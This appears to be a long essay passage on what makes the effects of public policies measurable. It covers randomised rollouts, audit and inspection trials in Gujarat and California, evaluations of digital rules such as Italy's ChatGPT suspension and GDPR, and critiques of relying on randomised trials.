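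Evaluators can sometimes make a policy's effects easier to measure by testing one part of it. Congdon and colleagues illustrate this with "broken windows" policing, the idea that police can prevent serious crime by cracking down on minor disorder. Assigning a policing strategy to cities at random would be expensive and would leave the evaluator with few cities to compare. The evaluator could instead park used cars in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, break the windows of half of them, and see whether more serious crime follows. If disorder turned out to have no effect on crime, and the strategy could work only by reducing disorder, the larger trial would be unnecessary. A positive result would be less conclusive, because the evaluator would still have to find out how much disorder the police can prevent.

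The ranking is partly right, because certain conditions make effects easier to measure and small cash transfers tend to meet most of them. An unfamiliar policy's type therefore gives a reasonable first guess about how measurable its effects are, but it is a poor substitute for checking the conditions. For example, the effects of a new rule that covers twelve firms are difficult to measure mainly because there are so few firms, and the effects of a cash transfer to the same firms would be no easier to measure.

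## The view that rollout and records matter more than type

Officials settle many of these conditions after choosing the type of policy. They decide whether a rule starts everywhere on the same day or in a few districts first, whether anyone measures the problem beforehand, and whether researchers can see the results. On a second view, these decisions explain most of why some policies have measurable effects and others don't. Cash transfers look easier to evaluate than regulation because researchers have run many of them as trials, while legislatures usually apply a rule to everybody at once and rarely check what happened.

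If this view is right, much of the evidence that some policy types are easier to measure than others reflects how each type is usually rolled out and recorded. A regulator that chose at random who a rule applied to, and kept good records, could learn as much about the rule's effects as a charity can about the effects of handing out money.

### Designing a rule so that someone can test it

The economist Michael Greenstone made this case for American regulation. Greenstone (2009), in *Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation*, complained that US agencies analyse most rules only before they take effect, when they know least about them. In the 1970s, for example, people commonly claimed that catalytic converters would add as much as $300 to the cost of a car, and the big American carmakers said that fuel economy could fall by 20 per cent. The converters cost about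 $165, and the first model to have one was 13.5 per cent more economical than its predecessor. (The carmaker may have improved other parts too, so even this comparison does not isolate the converter's effect.)

Greenstone wanted regulators to copy how the US Food and Drug Administration tests medicines, which starts with trials on 15 to 30 people. Regulators would first launch a rule on a small scale or let states try different versions. Independent researchers would evaluate it, and the government would publish the data with names removed. A review board would then decide whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Each rule would have a deadline for this decision. The rule would lapse if the board missed the deadline, and the government would extend it to everyone if the board approved it.

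An OECD working paper written with the Australian government's evaluation centre gives similar advice, based on a less radical argument. *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials* (Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) lists signs that a particular method might be feasible. A trial, for example, needs someone who can randomise which people, schools or businesses take part. Almost any method needs outcome data that exist or can be collected, a large enough sample and a credible counterfactual. None of these requirements concerns whether the policy redistributes income, regulates conduct or funds research.

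They also suggest creating a control group without permanently denying anyone a benefit, by randomising who comes off a waiting list first or the order in which regions start. Officials have to plan a trial before the policy begins, but evaluators can often use other methods afterwards if the data are available.

A staggered start is probably the more useful option for a regulator, because everyone ends up under the same rule. Suppose a city introduces a safety rule for restaurant kitchens and draws lots so that half of its districts start in January and the rest in July. Both groups have been having 10 staff burns per 100 kitchens every half-year. The rule prevents 1 burn per 100 kitchens in its first half-year and 3 in each later one, once staff are used to it. By the end of June, the early districts have had 9 burns per 100 kitchens and the later districts 10, so the evaluator correctly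 estimates that the rule prevented 1.

In the second half of the year, the early districts have 7 burns and the later ones 9. An evaluator who now uses the early districts as the control group will calculate

(9 − 10) − (7 − 9) = +1

and conclude that the rule causes burns. The mistake is to treat the early districts as a guide to life without the rule, when the rule is still reducing their burns. A staggered start therefore gives a clean comparison only until the last group begins. If the effects take ten years to appear, a delay of six months is not much help.

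A baseline measurement, taken before the policy starts, makes the comparison more precise. If r is the correlation between a firm's outcomes before and after the policy starts, adjusting for the baseline multiplies the minimum detectable effect by about √(1 − r²), which is 0.6 when r = 0.8. In a trial with six firms in each group, this reduces the minimum detectable effect from about 1.8σ to about 1.1σ, roughly the same improvement as having nearly three times as many firms.

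Still, 1.1σ is a large effect, enough to move a firm from the median to about the 86th percentile. Good records can therefore partly make up for the shortage of firms, but a rule that covers a dozen companies remains hard to evaluate however carefully officials introduce it.

Evaluators also need access to the records. Jacobzone and colleagues report that officials often interpret privacy law so strictly that even government researchers struggle to get data for legitimate work. Departments also label the same firm differently. The courts in Chile and Croatia, for instance, had detailed electronic records, but merging them with firms' tax records was very difficult. The Netherlands has reduced this problem by giving its statistics agency access to the data of all government bodies, so researchers have one place to ask.

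### Experiments with auditors and inspectors

A government can run a trial of regulation by changing how it enforces the law at half of all factories, as happened in the Indian state of Gujarat. It doesn't have to exempt half of them from the law, which would be impractical.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, who therefore had a reason to please them. A typical plant paid about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

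Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat to a treatment group. For two years, these plants had to accept an auditor chosen at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending partly on accuracy.

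The researchers made the same repeat measurements at some of the control plants. They found that 29 per cent of audit readings there falsely put the plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Auditors in the treatment group were 80 per cent less likely to make such a false report. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey of both groups found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treatment plants. The dirtiest plants had made the largest reductions, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them.

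The independent measurements were essential because auditors in the treatment group were more honest, and so reported more pollution, than those in the control group. An evaluator with only the audit reports could have concluded that the reform increased pollution. The number of plants also mattered. By the formula above, a simple comparison of 473 plants has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.26σ, so a reduction of 0.21σ was close to the limit of what the researchers could detect, even with several readings at each plant.

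Duflo and colleagues also introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment of auditors, higher pay or repeat measurements. The result comes from one state, Gujarat, and regulators elsewhere may not punish heavy polluters as often.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, for its own purposes. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces that the agency had not picked. Each control came from the same industry and region as the inspected workplace it was matched with, and where several were available, the researchers chose the one closest in size.

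Levine (2012) told Congress that the study found inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and injury compensation costs by 26 per cent. The reductions appeared to last for at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. Inspected firms were no more likely to close, with 4.4 per cent failing by 2006 compared with 5.6 per cent of the controls. The researchers also found no significant effect on jobs, payroll or sales, but some of these estimates were imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sales ran from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so a substantial loss of business remains possible.

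The researchers used workers' compensation claims to measure injuries, because an inspection does not change a firm's reasons for recording those. Firms also keep an injury log for the regulator, but inspectors often tell them to fill it in more thoroughly, so an inspection can increase the number of recorded injuries even if no more workers are hurt. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

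The federal regulator also runs a voluntary scheme that recognises firms with good safety practices. It reports that members have injury rates far below their industry's average, but low injury rates are a condition of membership. Levine asks readers to imagine that 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the scheme's methods, and that the methods do nothing. Two years later, some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. Their records will show that injuries fell after they adopted the methods.

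The strongest evidence I have found that rollout can matter more than type comes from comparing the inspections with the voluntary scheme. The two have the same purpose, and injuries are the natural outcome to measure. Researchers could estimate the effect of the inspections because an agency chose at random whom to inspect, but they can't learn the effect of the scheme from its members' injury rates.

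Neither experiment measured the effects of the rules themselves, because every plant in Gujarat had to obey the same pollution limits and every firm in California the same safety rules. Levine argues that the Californian results are indirect evidence in favour of the rules, because inspectors who enforced costly and useless rules would have hurt firms without protecting workers. This is reasonable, but the study could not measure how far the threat of an inspection, which may be most of what a safety regulator contributes, improves safety at firms that inspectors never visit.

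Ferraro, Cherry and colleagues (2023), in a call for more experiments in environmental programmes, still recommend comparing different versions of a programme. Managers often have the authority to vary how they run a programme, for example by inspecting some factories in person and others remotely, whereas withholding it may require political and legal approval. The evaluator learns which version works better but may never learn whether either is worth having.

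### What researchers have measured about digital rules

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT had some of the features of an experiment, though nobody designed it as one. On 1 April 2023, the Italian data protection authority blocked the chatbot over privacy concerns, and it lifted the block in late April. The decision was sudden, and neighbouring countries did not follow it. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, already had a record of some people's work, because it logs every public action with the time and the user's name.

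Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used these logs to follow more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April, to avoid the Easter holiday. In the two working days after the ban, less experienced Italian programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on a given day, and the quality of their work improved. Experienced programmers' output hardly changed overall, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs.

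One possible explanation is that ChatGPT's mistakes wasted more of beginners' time than the tool saved. Another is that something else happened in Italy that week. The study covers thousands of programmers but only one country with a ban, so it shares a weakness with the research on Alaska's dividend.

The estimates also changed substantially between versions. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the same study, measured the hourly output of about 8,000 professional programmers and found that Italian output fell by around 50 per cent for two working days, then recovered. The later version used a larger sample and different measures, and its main effect is in the opposite direction. Good logs and a sudden start made it easy to produce an estimate quickly, but did not make it robust.

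The study also measured access to only one product for a few days. GitHub's own AI assistant still worked, and tentative evidence suggests that Italians used virtual private networks to get around the block. The authority had imposed the block to protect personal data, but Kreitmeir and Raschky did not measure whether anyone's data became safer.

New York City's law on hiring algorithms left much poorer records. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

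An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have used the wide discretion the law allows to decide that its tool is not covered, or may not use such a tool at all. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without a list of employers who use the tools, so the missing audits do not show that about 95 per cent of employers broke the law.

The audits that employers did publish are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected each group more than four-fifths as often as the group it selected most. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have found a reason not to publish, which would be the same selection problem as in the voluntary safety scheme.

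A later audit showed how much the count depends on who does the counting. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Neither figure measures whether hiring has become fairer. To measure that, an evaluator would need to know how often employers rejected similar applicants of different races before and after the law, and the law did not create a baseline.

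The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply across the whole European Union in May 2018, so no member state could serve as a control group. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) studied its effects with data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The paper concluded that the regulation caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model of the market, it estimated that consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps.

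These estimates depend heavily on timing and on the model. If Google changed its own requirements for apps around the same time, some of the departures might have happened anyway. Even if the estimates are correct, they leave out whatever privacy consumers gained, which was the purpose of the regulation.

### Whether evaluators measure costs more often than benefits

Critics of regulation can object to the large cost in this last study, while defenders can object that the study doesn't weigh that cost against any benefit. This raises a more general suspicion that evaluators measure the costs of rules more often than the benefits and so make regulation look worse than it is.

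| Policy studied | Compliance | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's audit reform | False reports | Audit fees | Lower pollution |
| California's inspections | Not measured | Jobs, payroll, sales, closures | Fewer injuries |
| Italy's ChatGPT suspension | Signs of evasion | Coding output | Not measured |
| New York's hiring law | Published audits and notices | Not measured | Not measured |
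| GDPR and apps | Not measured | Lost apps, consumer losses | Not measured |

The three digital rules fit the suspicion fairly well. For each one, researchers measured a cost, compliance or both, but not the benefit that the rule's authors wanted. (In the Italian case, the expected cost turned out to be partly a gain.) The two older policies do not fit. Five studies are too few to settle the matter, especially since they are not a random sample of studies of regulation.

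Evidence from a larger set of environmental rules counts against the suspicion. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarised nine case studies that together compared 34 forecasts with actual outcomes. The forecasts slightly overstated both costs and benefits. But he notes that actual costs are hard to observe directly because firms treat them as confidential, while large public databases often let researchers track emissions into the air and water.

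In one of the case studies, researchers compared paper mills covered by a rule on toxic pollution with mills it did not cover. Chloroform releases fell by nearly as much as the government had forecast, benzene and similar compounds fell by about half as much, and particulates did not fall significantly. The mills' emissions were on record, so the researchers could check the forecasts for each pollutant separately.

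Costs are easier to observe when firms trade something at a public price. An American rule on renewable fuels created credits that fuel suppliers could buy and sell, and the credit price gave researchers an upper bound on how much the rule added to fuel prices. In 2013 the credit price exceeded the government's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 per cent. Speculation probably explained part of this, but the average credit price was also well above the estimate.

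Whether an evaluator measures a cost or a benefit therefore seems to depend largely on which one somebody was already recording. Regulators have spent decades monitoring smoke and waste water, so the benefits of environmental rules are often easier to observe than the costs. App stores and code-sharing websites record commercial activity and work, but there is no similar log of privacy violations or unfair rejections. Costs are easier to observe than benefits in these digital studies, though not in regulation generally. A government could reduce this imbalance by starting to record the harm before it introduces the rule.

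### Why governments rarely look back

A sceptic could reasonably say that good rollouts and good records do not make policies measurable in practice, because governments almost never use them to evaluate rules. Morgenstern writes that US agencies routinely forecast the effects of major new rules but seldom measure them afterwards. According to Ferraro and colleagues, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture each ran fewer than half a dozen formal experiments within their environmental programmes in 30 years. Ferraro and colleagues knew of only one such experiment in a government programme in Europe.

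Ferraro and colleagues reply that the obstacles are habits and incentives. Environmental agencies mostly employ lawyers, engineers and natural scientists, who don't usually run trials on human behaviour. Programme managers are rewarded for spending their budgets, avoiding lawsuits and pleasing funders, and a trial may show that their programme doesn't work. Ferraro and colleagues also think agencies can get results sooner by measuring something that changes early, such as pollution instead of illness.

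This explains why agencies rarely evaluate their own rules, but willing and funded outsiders have also struggled. The research institute behind Morgenstern's case studies first planned to examine whole classes of rules, such as all the limits on toxic air pollution issued under one section of the Clean Air Act, which would have prevented researchers from picking the rules that were easiest to study. Data problems made the plan fail, so the institute invited researchers to propose their own cases instead. The rules that have been evaluated are therefore probably more measurable than the rest, and we can't assume that all the others could be evaluated if someone took an interest.

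Greenstone's expiry dates are meant to force agencies to act, but the record of such dates is not encouraging. Colorado passed one of the first general sunset laws in 1976, and other states followed. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* says research on their effectiveness is mixed and that several states later repealed them. Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* offers a political explanation. Once an experimental policy begins, its beneficiaries organise to keep it and its critics organise to change it, and each side publishes its own evidence, so the review becomes another round of negotiation.

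Repeal by default can also end rules that work. Suppose a rule's true effect is half the minimum detectable effect of its evaluation. The effect is then 1.4 standard errors, and the chance of a statistically significant result is only about 29 per cent, so a board that required one would probably let the rule lapse. Opponents could also end a rule by underfunding the board so that it missed the deadline. An expiry date makes more sense for a rule that covers thousands of restaurants than for one that covers a dozen firms, because an evaluation is likely to detect a modest benefit only in the first case.

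### When firms know that a trial will influence policy

Even a well-designed trial can mislead if firms expect the government to act on the results. In a draft paper, *The Paradox of Policy-Relevant RCTs and Natural Experiments*, Chemla and Hennessy (2016) show how this happens in a mathematical model of firms that invest under a pollution cap.

In a simplified example, each firm in an industry can build a production line that costs 100 and lasts five years. The line earns 30 in each year without a cap on pollution and nothing in other years. If the government abolished the cap for good, the line would earn 150 and every firm would build one, whereas no firm would build one if the cap were permanent. Abolishing the cap for good therefore has a large effect on investment.

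The government doesn't know this, so it runs a trial. It exempts a random half of the firms from the cap for one year, after which it will either abolish or restore the cap for everyone. All firms have to decide at the start of the year whether to build. Let p be the probability that firms assign to the cap being abolished. An exempt firm expects to earn 30 + 120p from the line, and a capped firm expects to earn 120p. A firm builds if it expects to earn more than 100.

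| Firms' estimate of p | Exempt firm expects | Capped firm expects | Who builds | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 60 | Nobody | None |
| 0.7 | 114 | 84 | Exempt firms | Large |
| 0.9 | 138 | 108 | Everybody | None |

The true effect of abolishing the cap is the same in all three rows, but the evaluator estimates it correctly in only one. In the other two, the comparison partly measures what firms believe the government will do next. Randomisation worked perfectly, and a larger sample would not remove this error.

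Each firm in the model plans ahead but is too small to influence the trial's result, so none is trying to manipulate it. The problem disappears if the government cannot change the policy afterwards or intends to ignore the evidence, which is the paradox in the title. Firms' beliefs about future policy can also depend on what the evaluator wants to learn. A firm that stands to gain most from abolishing the cap may build nothing during the trial, because it expects the government to see how much its industry would pollute and restore the cap.

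How much this matters depends on what the policy asks firms to do. In the model, the difference between treated and control firms is reliable only if firms can adjust their investment smoothly, with no fixed costs, and can resell equipment for what they paid. Building a factory does not meet these conditions, but many everyday decisions come closer. For example, an auditor in Gujarat could report honestly one season and dishonestly the next. Even there, Duflo and colleagues thought the scheme's two-year limit might have weakened auditors' reasons to behave well, since they could not count on staying in it. If so, a permanent reform would have a larger effect than the study measured.

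Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by studying lotteries that governments already hold for other reasons. Cal/OSHA chose which firms to inspect by lottery, and researchers analysed the results years later, so firms had little reason to think their injury rates would affect whether inspections continued. In a planned trial, researchers could ask firms what they expect the government to do and take the answers into account. Chemla and Hennessy accept that this can work, but show that very different true effects would sometimes produce the same measured result, as the two zeros in the table suggest for different beliefs.

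Expiry dates make the problem worse, because firms know exactly when the evidence will decide the rule's future. JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, warns that if an AI law has a vague expiry clause, companies may not know how far to change their operations for a law that might soon disappear. It suggests objective criteria and independent evaluators. Clear criteria would reduce the uncertainty, but companies would also know which results would end the rule. In Chemla and Hennessy's model, firms have no incentive to try to influence the results, because no single firm can change them. A dozen AI developers could have that incentive, since each could account for a large part of the evidence.

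## The view that the ranking comes from evaluators' preferred methods

Most of the convincing studies so far used random assignment, whether they examined cash payments, factory audits or safety inspections. A third view is that the ranking of policy types comes more from this reliance on randomisation than from the policies themselves. If evaluators treat a randomised trial as the standard of proof, policies they can assign to individuals look measurable and the rest look unmeasurable.

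### From a preferred method to a biased agenda

Khosrowi makes this argument, drawing on work with the philosopher Julian Reiss, and Ravallion makes a similar one about development economics. The harm they describe is a form of what Parkhurst (2017), in *The politics of evidence*, calls issue bias, where appeals to evidence can focus a debate on some questions and leave other concerns neglected. He gives the example of a medical commentary that called for evidence-based policy on dog ownership and weighed the risk of attacks against the psychological benefits to owners. He points out that neighbours may care more about noise, and that many owners would love their dogs whatever the health benefits.

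Applied to trials, the argument has four steps:

1. The institutions that grade evidence put randomised trials at the top.
2. Evaluators can run trials mainly on policies that they can assign to individuals or other small units.
3. Other policies therefore have little top-ranked evidence, and people conclude that their effects are unmeasurable.
4. Researchers and governments turn their attention to the policies that have top-ranked evidence.

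The claim about grading is largely true. J-PAL, an influential research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, evaluates policies only through trials. According to Ravallion, 19 per cent of the World Bank's impact evaluations before 2005 used randomisation, compared with more than 80 per cent of those that began between 2007 and 2010. But he also cites a count that found that only 10 per cent of development economics papers in 14 journals were trials. The preference seems to be stronger among organisations that fund and grade evaluations than among researchers in general.

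Trials do suit some subjects better than others. Among more than 2,200 published evaluations in developing countries, 83 per cent of those on health, nutrition and population used a trial, compared with under a third of those on transport, energy or economic policy. An evaluator can give vitamins to half the children in a school, but a new exchange rate applies to everyone in the country. Researchers can sometimes get around this limit, as they did by randomising whole villages in Kenya and the way industrial plants got their auditors in Gujarat.

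The argument explains least in its step from "no trial" to "unmeasurable". Evaluators' preference for trials can account for part of the ranking. If they dropped it, policies that can't be randomly assigned would look more measurable, because evaluators would give more credit to other designs. But most of the conditions behind the ranking would remain. A difference-in-differences study of twelve firms would still have a large standard error, a benefit that takes twenty years to appear could not be observed sooner by any method, and spillovers would still spoil any comparison group, randomised or not.

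It is harder to establish that the preference for randomised trials shifts attention towards policies that can be randomised. Ravallion says that many economists have looked for something to randomise, and have turned to other questions when they could not randomise the policy itself. The World Bank's evaluation office found that the bank's impact evaluations fitted poorly with its priorities. Governments may have contributed to that by choosing programmes that were unlikely to embarrass them. Evaluations without randomisation also multiplied after 2000, so trials did not simply replace them. Ravallion concedes that nobody knows what researchers would have learned if they had spent the same money and effort elsewhere, so there is no comparison for testing the claim that trials displaced better research.

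### What an average leaves out

Even where a trial is easy to run, its main result is an average, and very different policies can produce the same average. In this example, four people have the following incomes, in thousands of dollars a year.

| Person | No policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Ben | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| Cara | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Dev | 40 | 42 | 50 |
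| Average | 25 | 27 | 27 |

Both policies raise the average by 2. Policy A gives everyone the same amount, while policy B takes money from the two poorest people and makes the richest much richer. A large trial on people like these would show the same average effect for both.

Khosrowi (2018) concludes in *Trade-offs between Epistemic and Moral Values in Evidence-Based Policy* that standard trial evidence serves some moral aims better than others. A minister who wants to raise total income can act on the average effect from a trial, but one who gives priority to the worst off, or who refuses to make anyone poorer, needs to know how the gains and losses are spread, which the average doesn't show.

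However, a trial can measure more than average income. The evaluator could count how many people in each group have less than 8. Under policy B, a quarter of the treated group would fall below that line, and nobody in the control group would. The evaluator could also compare the gap between rich and poor in the two groups. Randomisation makes these comparisons as trustworthy as a comparison of average incomes, so a trial can measure some distributive aims if its designers choose the right outcomes.

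The trial still can't show which individuals gained. A policy C could reverse the order of incomes, so that Ana earns 40, Ben 30, Cara 20 and Dev 10. The average, the poverty rate and the gap between rich and poor would all stay the same, so the trial would show no effect on them, even though Ana gained 30 and Dev lost 30.

If the evaluator recorded incomes beforehand, she could estimate separate effects for people who started poor and people who started rich. This is called subgroup analysis, and it requires much more data. With n people in each arm of the trial, the average effect has a standard error of σ√(2/n). If half the people in each arm started poor, each subgroup's effect has a standard error of σ√(4/n), and the difference between the two effects has a standard error of

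√(4σ²/n + 4σ²/n) = σ√(8/n).

That is twice the standard error of the average effect, so the evaluator needs four times as many people to detect a difference as large as that effect, and sixteen times as many to detect a difference half as large.

Testing many subgroups also produces false findings. If a policy has no effect on anyone and the evaluator runs ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Even when a difference between subgroups is real, the trait that defines them may not be its cause. In Khosrowi's example, people who have owned a business seem to gain more from small loans, but this may be because they are more likely to have studied business. The loan lottery doesn't rule this out, because it didn't randomise who had owned a business.

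Evaluation bodies have good reason to distrust subgroup results, but some ignore them altogether. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, rated programmes on their average effects and excluded subgroup results.

An average effect can hide opposite effects on different groups, as an American housing experiment shows. From 1994, the US housing department enrolled about 4,600 poor families who lived in public housing. It randomly offered some an ordinary rent voucher and others a voucher they could use only in neighbourhoods with little poverty, while a control group got neither. *Mechanism Experiments and Policy Evaluations* (Ludwig, Kling and Mullainathan, 2011) reports that moving with the restricted voucher improved some kinds of behaviour among teenage girls but worsened them among teenage boys.

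This is a problem for the claim that redistribution is the easiest type to evaluate. A redistributive policy is meant to change how much some groups have relative to others, but trials of cash payments usually measure the average effect on recipients and leave out taxpayers. When every recipient is poor, an average gain is at least good evidence that the poor as a group are better off. But if a tax reform affects everyone, an evaluator could measure its average effect precisely and learn almost nothing about whether it achieved its purpose.

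### Testing the mechanism instead of the policy

Ludwig and colleagues think that critics of trials often object to only one kind, in which researchers test the closest copy of a policy they can make. They recommend more mechanism experiments, which test a causal link that a policy depends on, even if no government would adopt the thing being tested.

Their main example is the broken-windows experiment with parked cars, which tests whether disorder leads to serious crime but not whether the police can reduce disorder. A trial of the policing strategy would measure both links together, including the noise from each. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo used essentially the parked-car design in the 1960s, and his study helped inspire the theory that New York's police applied in the 1990s.

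Suppose earlier research shows that the strategy cuts minor disorder by 20 per cent, and the experiment shows that each 10 per cent cut in disorder reduces serious crime by 3 per cent. The strategy should reduce serious crime by about 6 per cent. This calculation assumes that the strategy affects crime only by reducing disorder. If extra patrols also frighten burglars directly, 6 per cent is too low, and if they make residents less willing to talk to the police, it may be too high.

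A mechanism experiment can also use families to test an assumption behind a neighbourhood policy. A government might subsidise grocery shops in poor areas, hoping that better access to fresh food will reduce obesity. A trial of the subsidy would need many neighbourhoods and a lot of money. Ludwig and colleagues suggest delivering free fruit and vegetables to randomly chosen families instead. If hundreds of dollars' worth of food a month didn't affect the families' weight, a new grocery shop probably wouldn't either.

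That conclusion holds only if eating habits change quickly and don't depend much on what the neighbours eat. If habits spread through a neighbourhood over several years, the researchers would have to supply whole neighbourhoods for that long, and the experiment would lose most of its cost advantage. Ludwig and colleagues also accept that researchers usually need to follow a promising result with a trial of the real policy, because officials may carry it out badly.

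Mechanism experiments weaken the complaint that trials can inform only policies that governments can assign to individuals. But they are least useful when a policy works through many interacting causes.

### Following the steps in a single case

Process tracing doesn't need a control group. The investigator sets out the steps by which a policy could have led to a particular outcome, then looks for evidence that each step happened and that rival explanations are wrong.

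Take a factory that fitted guards to its machines soon after a safety rule came into force. The rule may have been the reason, or the factory may have planned the guards anyway. An order for them dated before anyone had proposed the rule would count heavily against the rule. A memo from the manager that cites the rule would count in its favour. Suppose the investigator starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely, and would expect to find such a memo in 60 per cent of cases where the rule was the reason and 10 per cent of cases where it wasn't. Finding the memo raises the probability that the rule was the reason to

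0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 86 per cent.

The percentages are guesses, which is a weakness, and managers may write memos to impress a regulator. Even a perfect investigation would show only why this factory fitted its guards, not how many injuries the guards prevented or what happened at other factories.

Redistribution's large number of recipients, usually an advantage for evaluation, becomes a disadvantage in process tracing. An investigator can interview the managers of all twelve firms under a rule and read their internal documents, but can't do the same for 10,000 households. Having few organisations can therefore help an investigator find out whether a policy changed what particular ones did, but it remains a serious problem for estimating the average effect.

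### Carrying a result to a new place

Officials usually want to know what a policy will do for them, not what it did for someone else. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright treats this as a matter of building a valid argument. As Khosrowi sets it out, the argument needs three premises:

- The policy contributed to the outcome in the place where researchers studied it.
- If it did so there, it can do so in the new place, provided that the necessary supporting factors are present.
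- Those supporting factors are present in the new place.

A trial supports only the first premise. Alley gates may reduce burglary in one town because residents lock them, but they will do little in a town where residents leave them open or where burglars usually enter through the front door.

A trial in Kenya shows how easily researchers can miss a supporting factor. A charity gave some schools money to hire an extra teacher on a short contract, and the children these teachers taught got better test scores. When other researchers repeated the programme on a larger scale, with the government running part of it, scores improved only where the charity was in charge. Ravallion cites the case to warn about trials that depend on a capable partner.

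Evaluators can sometimes adjust for known differences. Suppose a training course raises weekly earnings by $40 for people under 30 and by $10 for older people. In a city where half the trainees are under 30, the average effect is $25. In a city where only a tenth are, the predicted effect is

0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = $13.

The prediction assumes that age matters in the same way in both cities. Checking this can lead to a problem philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. If evaluators can only find out whether the cities are alike by running the course in the second one, they could measure its effect there directly and wouldn't need the original trial. Khosrowi suggests that process tracing and interviews can supply some of the missing knowledge, but he doesn't think anyone has a reliable method for getting it.

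Cartwright's requirement applies to every method, so it is no reason to prefer a weaker study to a trial. But it does reduce the advantage of cash transfers in the ranking, because hundreds of good trials elsewhere don't establish a transfer's effect in a new country. The government there may still have to measure it.

### Whether easily tested policies have small effects

The preference for trials would matter more if the policies that suit trials also achieved the least. Stevenson's 2023 law review article, *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, gives some reason to think they do. She claims that most criminal-justice interventions tested in trials had little or no lasting effect, and that those that succeeded usually failed when tried elsewhere.

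Her evidence includes a survey of 122 trials over fifty years, covering programmes such as counselling, job training, drug courts and boot camps. Only 29 found a statistically significant benefit, and 77 found any difference in the desired direction.

These figures are compatible with most programmes doing little and a substantial minority helping. If none of the programmes had any effect, about 3 would have shown a significant benefit by chance. If 27 per cent worked well enough for a trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit, and the rest did nothing, we would expect about 29 significant benefits and 77 results in the desired direction, which matches the survey. Other mixtures would also fit, including some in which certain programmes do harm, and unpublished failures would lower the share that work.

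Attempts to repeat successes are more discouraging. An experiment in Minneapolis found that arresting people accused of domestic violence reduced repeat incidents, and police forces across the United States adopted the practice. Only one of six later trials found a significant benefit. In Hawaii, a probation scheme with quick, mild punishment for every violation greatly reduced drug use, and at least 160 places copied it before trials at five other sites found no detectable improvement. Summer jobs for teenagers are an exception, since studies in several cities have found that they reduce offending, although they don't seem to raise later earnings.

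Stevenson concludes that social forces tend to push people back to where they would have been anyway. Another explanation is that researchers tend to run trials of modest policies. The sociologist Peter Rossi joked that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated. Researchers can't ethically make people much worse off, and can rarely afford to make them much better off. They also tend not to test effects that seem obvious, such as whether food fills hungry people's stomachs.

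Natural experiments have a similar limit. When courts assign cases at random to strict and lenient judges, researchers may be able to compare sentences of four and twelve months, but not five years in prison with never having been arrested, because they don't find similar groups whose treatment differs that much.

A policy that is easy to test can still have a large effect. Stevenson acknowledges that vaccines are easy to assign and can have very large effects, though she limits her claim to social interventions. California's random safety inspections also reduced injuries for years. The failure of small programmes does not show that sweeping reforms work, either. If such reforms had very large effects, evaluators could detect those effects with fewer units, which would partly make up for the lack of a trial. Stevenson regards wholesale reform as uncertain because nobody can try it on a small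 scale first.

### Why defenders of trials want strict standards

Defenders of randomised trials can accept that their method misses important policies and still object to relaxing the standard, because they argue that weaker methods let ineffective policies appear to work. A researcher who studies a programme without randomisation has to choose a comparison group, a set of control variables and a statistical model, and each choice can produce a benefit that isn't real. In a survey of European economists that Stevenson cites, 36 per cent admitted searching for control variables until they got the result they wanted.

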